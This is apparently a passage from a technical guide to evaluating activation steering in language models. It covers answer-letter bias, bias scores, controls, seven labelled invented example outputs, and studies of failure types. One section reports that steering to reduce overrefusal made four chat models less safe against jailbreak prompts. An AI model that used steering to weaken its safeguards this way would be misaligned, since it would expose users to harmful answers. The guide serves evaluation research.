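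The part of the vector that most directly changes the choice between letters made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remaining 84.6% produced 1.0%. Computing the vector from activations before the options appeared removed nearly all of the effect. However, taking the letter part out of the vector didn't make steering follow the meaning any better.

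The result also depends on the task. On natural language inference, steering followed the letters in three of the four models and the meaning in Qwen. On a set of moral judgements about everyday actions, steering followed the meaning overall. An evaluator therefore has to run the test for each vector and model.

Even a vector that passes a multiple-choice test may behave differently in free text. Gao and colleagues reran published vectors in two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly raised the multiple-choice score but didn't increase refusals in written answers. The sycophancy vector made written answers more sycophantic, even though it slightly lowered the multiple-choice score.

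### Count every kind of answer

Reordering the answer options is most informative alongside a full count of the answers, because opposite shifts can cancel out in an average. This happened when the contradiction vector flipped all of Llama's answers about family relationships.

The count should include answers such as "unknown". *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) examines a social bias test with deliberately ambiguous questions, for which "unknown" is the right answer. Its bias score is

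score = commit rate × (2 × stereotype preference − 1)

where the commit rate is the share of questions on which the model picks a person, and stereotype preference is the share of those picks that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model always picks someone and fits the stereotype 70% of the time. Its score is 0.4. If it starts answering "unknown" to half the questions and its picks stay just as stereotyped, the score falls to 0.2.

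The researchers then tested prompts that included an instruction to abstain, without steering. In Qwen2.5 7B, "unknown" answers about age rose from 2.1% to 23.4% and stereotyped answers fell from 52.1% to 32.4%. If both figures are shares of all the questions, answering less often would by itself have reduced stereotyped answers to about 41%, a little over half of the fall. A steering vector that produces a similar drop may therefore do little more than make the model decline to answer.

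### Check whether the reasoning supports the answer

The last check applies to fluent, relevant outputs that contain reasoning. A high coherence score can't replace this check. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reprints a judge prompt, widely used for steered personas, which states that a completely incorrect answer can still score 100 for coherence.

An evaluator can remove the final answer, give the reasoning to a second reader and ask what answer it supports. If the reader reaches the model's answer, the mistake is in the facts or steps; if not, the model's answer doesn't follow from its reasoning. The reader shouldn't know the correct answer, and should judge the unsteered model's mistakes in the same way. Cox and colleagues didn't make this comparison when they classified faulty reasoning.

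### Four controls

The checks so far describe the damage. Controls help to explain it.

Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector show what any change of that size would do to the model. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), random vectors left perplexity near the baseline. A vector meant to suppress fabrication, computed from response tokens, raised perplexity to 276 at a strength of −1.5. The matching vector from the last prompt token raised it to only 14 and steered more effectively. The damage therefore depended heavily on the vector's direction or length.

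Random numbers are a weak control. Yang and colleagues instead shuffled their examples between the two groups before taking the difference of means, which gives a vector built from real activations but without the concept. They also found that reversing the sign of their vectors removed or reversed the gains that some weak settings had produced on unrelated tests. This is hard to explain if any small disturbance could have produced those gains.

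One test replaces the steering vector with a constant bonus to one label's logit, like the one Yuan and Vlachos used, equal to the average shift from steering. If the bonus changes the same individual answers as the vector, a preference for that label is enough to explain the result.

**Steering at selected tokens.** Steering only the reasoning tokens in one run and only the final answer tokens in another shows whether steering changed the model's reasoning or forced its conclusion.

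Steering at several strengths in both directions, with strength measured relative to the length of the activation vector, shows the order in which problems appear. In steered summaries, for example, invented facts appeared before any repetition did.

| Result | Points to |
|---|---|
| The unsteered model makes the same mistake | A weakness of the model, not of steering |
| A lenient search finds the right answer | A change of format |
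| The same letter wins wherever the options move, and a plain bonus reproduces it | Answer bias |
| Fluent text that a judge can't match to its prompt | Semantic drift |
| The answer follows its content to a new letter, and the reasoning contains a false step | Reasoning error |
| Symbols, loops or the same text for several prompts | Decoding corruption |
| Random vectors of equal length do as much damage | Too strong a push, whatever the direction |

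### Seven invented outputs

Suppose an evaluator tests a vector meant to make a model more cautious, using a multiple-choice question with options A, B and C. For the second steered run, the evaluator moves the option at A to C, the one at B to A, and the one at C to B.

| Question and options | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, options moved | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival time, leaving 14:10 and taking 50 minutes (14:50, 15:00, 15:10) | B | "50 minutes after 14:10 is 15:00. C" | "50 minutes after 14:10 is 15:00. C" | Answer bias |
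| Price of one pen if six cost $9 ($1.50, $1.25, $1.75) | A | "9 ÷ 6 = 1.25. B" | "9 ÷ 6 = 1.25. A" | Reasoning error |
| Largest planet (Jupiter, Mars, Venus) | A | A clear paragraph on using telescopes safely | Much the same paragraph | Semantic drift |
| Capital of Peru (Quito, Lima, La Paz) | B | "Lim Lim Lim §§ Lim Lim", up to the limit | The same | Decoding corruption |
| Metal that is liquid at room temperature (iron, mercury, copper) | B | "Copper wires need insulation. C" | "Copper wires need insulation. C" | Semantic drift and answer bias |
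| World's largest desert (Antarctica, Sahara, Gobi) | B | B | A | Wrong before steering |
| Boiling point of water at sea level (90 °C, 100 °C, 110 °C) | B | "It boils at 100 °C." | "It boils at 100 °C." | Correct, but no letter |

A strict scoring program would report that accuracy fell from six out of seven to zero. The zero includes four different failures, one mistake the model also made without steering, and one correct answer that the program marked wrong.

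Moving the options helps tell a biased answer from a reasoning error. In the train question, the model still picks C when C stands for 14:50, so the letter matters more than the time. This bias could be mistaken for a reasoning error because the answer doesn't follow from the arithmetic. In the question about pens, the model still picks $1.25 when that option moves, so its wrong answer comes from the division.

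The model's answers to the question about metals show two failures. The text is about wiring instead of melting points, which is semantic drift. The model also picks C on both runs, although C is copper on the first and iron on the second, which is answer bias. An evaluator who saw only the first run would have missed the bias, because copper seems to fit a text about wiring.

Choosing the same letter in all three rotations of one question could be a coincidence. A model guessing at random among three options would do so one time in nine, so diagnosing answer bias requires many questions.

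### Goyal and Daumé's three kinds of specificity

All of these checks apply to outputs the evaluator has thought to collect. Goyal and Daumé's study is about which prompts to collect. They call a steering method specific if it changes only the intended behaviour, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviours survive.
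- Robustness specificity means that those related behaviours also survive on unusual or hostile inputs.

One of the two problems this method was applied to was overrefusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour to preserve was refusing harmful requests, first in plain form and then with a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards).

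The study tested five steering methods on four chat models, using 256 examples to build each intervention and 100 to choose its settings. For overrefusal, the chosen setting had the largest gap between how often the model answered harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones. The examples to imitate also included refusals of harmful requests. Llama Guard 2, a safety model, judged whether answers were harmful. The jailbreak test combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests. The results below are for the difference-of-means method, before and after steering.

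| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe on harmful requests | Safe with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points across all five methods, although someone who looked only at the first two columns would probably be satisfied. The paper's text gives larger figures, such as 35 to 55% for Llama 3.1 8B, because it expresses the drop as a share of the starting score. Leaving out the examples of proper refusals made little difference.

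Goyal and Daumé found that overrefusal steering significantly reduced general ability in only one case. A vector trained directly on desired answers cut Qwen's accuracy on MMLU from 62% to 33% and raised its perplexity from about 4 to 16. But they used 500 questions per test, and drops of seven or eight points on MMLU in Llama 3.1 8B didn't count as significant, so steering may have caused other losses that users would notice.

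The other problem was faithfulness to a supplied passage, which models sometimes ignore when it contradicts what they learned in training. Steering made them rely on the passage more. The related behaviour was answering from memory, first with no passage and then with a distracting one. For example, when the question was who won the 1994 college basketball championship, the distracting passage named the 1996 winner. Difference of means again had the intended effect, but it also had a hidden side effect.

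| Model | Follows an updated passage | Correct with no passage | Correct with a distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

The vectors probably encode the instruction "use the passage" without the condition "if it is relevant". The scores don't prove this, since they count only exact matches with the right answer. Counting how often the model named the 1996 winner would show whether it copied from the passage or failed in some other way.

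Goyal and Daumé plotted the model's activations along the two main axes of variation and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak were close to harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests could therefore plausibly make it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones too, but two axes show only a small part of the activation space.

They also suggest that methods with larger benefits tend to be less robust, but this doesn't hold across models. Llama 3.1 8B gained the least on the main test of harmless requests, 4 to 10 points, and lost the most safety under jailbreaks, 19 to 30 points. One method made it refuse more requests on a second, harder set of harmless ones, and its safety under jailbreaks still fell by 19 points, so a general increase in willingness to answer can't fully explain the loss.

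The framework complements the cross-effect matrix, which covers many more behaviours but uses ordinary prompts. The framework doesn't identify the type of failure, so an evaluator would still have to run the answers that got worse through the checks above.

### Why steering misses its target

Steering can also fail to have the intended effect, and those failures need a different classification, by cause. In April 2026, Billa proposed one in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, based on activations instead of text. The prompts had one-token answers, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". For each prompt where the model's top choice wasn't the target, Billa measured five features of the activation, then used a clustering algorithm to group similar cases.

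One feature was how strongly the rest of the model reacts to a tiny random push. If *f* is the computation from the steered layer to the logits, *u* is a random direction of length one and ε is 1% of the activation's length, this sensitivity is

λ = average of ‖f(h + εu) − f(h)‖ / ε

over ten random directions. Four types of failure emerged.

| Type | Share of failures | Signature | Billa's advice |
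|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation points away from the steering vector | The model lacks the knowledge |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | All features look normal | Check whether the right token ranks second to fifth |
| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | High λ, and far from the average activation | Try a neighbouring layer |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Very low λ, and little of the concept | The model isn't processing the prompt |

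The ranges are wide because the mix differed greatly across the three sets of prompts. The clusters also overlapped, with silhouette scores between 0.32 and 0.59, where scores near 1 indicate cleanly separated groups.

The advice for the most common type is doubtful. An activation that points away from the vector may mean that the model doesn't know the answer, but if the vector represents "Paris", any prompt whose ordinary answer is "London" could look the same, and those are the prompts that steering is supposed to change. Billa's descriptions also refer to the "correct" token, which suggests that some of these cases were mistakes the model would have made without steering. Scoring the unsteered model first would identify those mistakes.

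Billa's types are based on the model's activations, while the four kinds of failure describe its output, so one can't replace the other. A prompt in the "wrong direction" group may produce flawless text that ignores the vector, and a prompt counted as a success may produce nonsense. When Billa steered a small OLMo model from London towards Paris, the steering worked perfectly by the activation-based standard, but the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "Paris, 16th arrondissement".

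The two classifications are most similar in the chaotic regime, where a small push has a large and unpredictable effect. Billa didn't sort the outputs by type of damage, though corrupted text might be expected in this regime. In a separate test on refusals, steering strengths of 2 and above made the text repetitive, which Billa attributes to leaving the region of ordinary activations.

Braun suggests another link between missing the target and damaging the text. The strength a vector needs may vary from prompt to prompt, so a single fixed strength could leave the output for one prompt unchanged and make the model repeat itself on another. Plotting the effect and the damage for each prompt, instead of averaging across prompts, would show whether this happens.

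Billa also compared the benefit of steering with its side effects by dividing the rise in the target token's probability by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic in Gemma 2 2B, this ratio was 0.84 at the layer Billa's method recommended and 0.09 at the middle layer. A better layer can therefore reduce side effects for the same benefit. But the ratio does not distinguish between kinds of change in the predictions, so an evaluator who moves the vector to a new layer still has to read the model's output.
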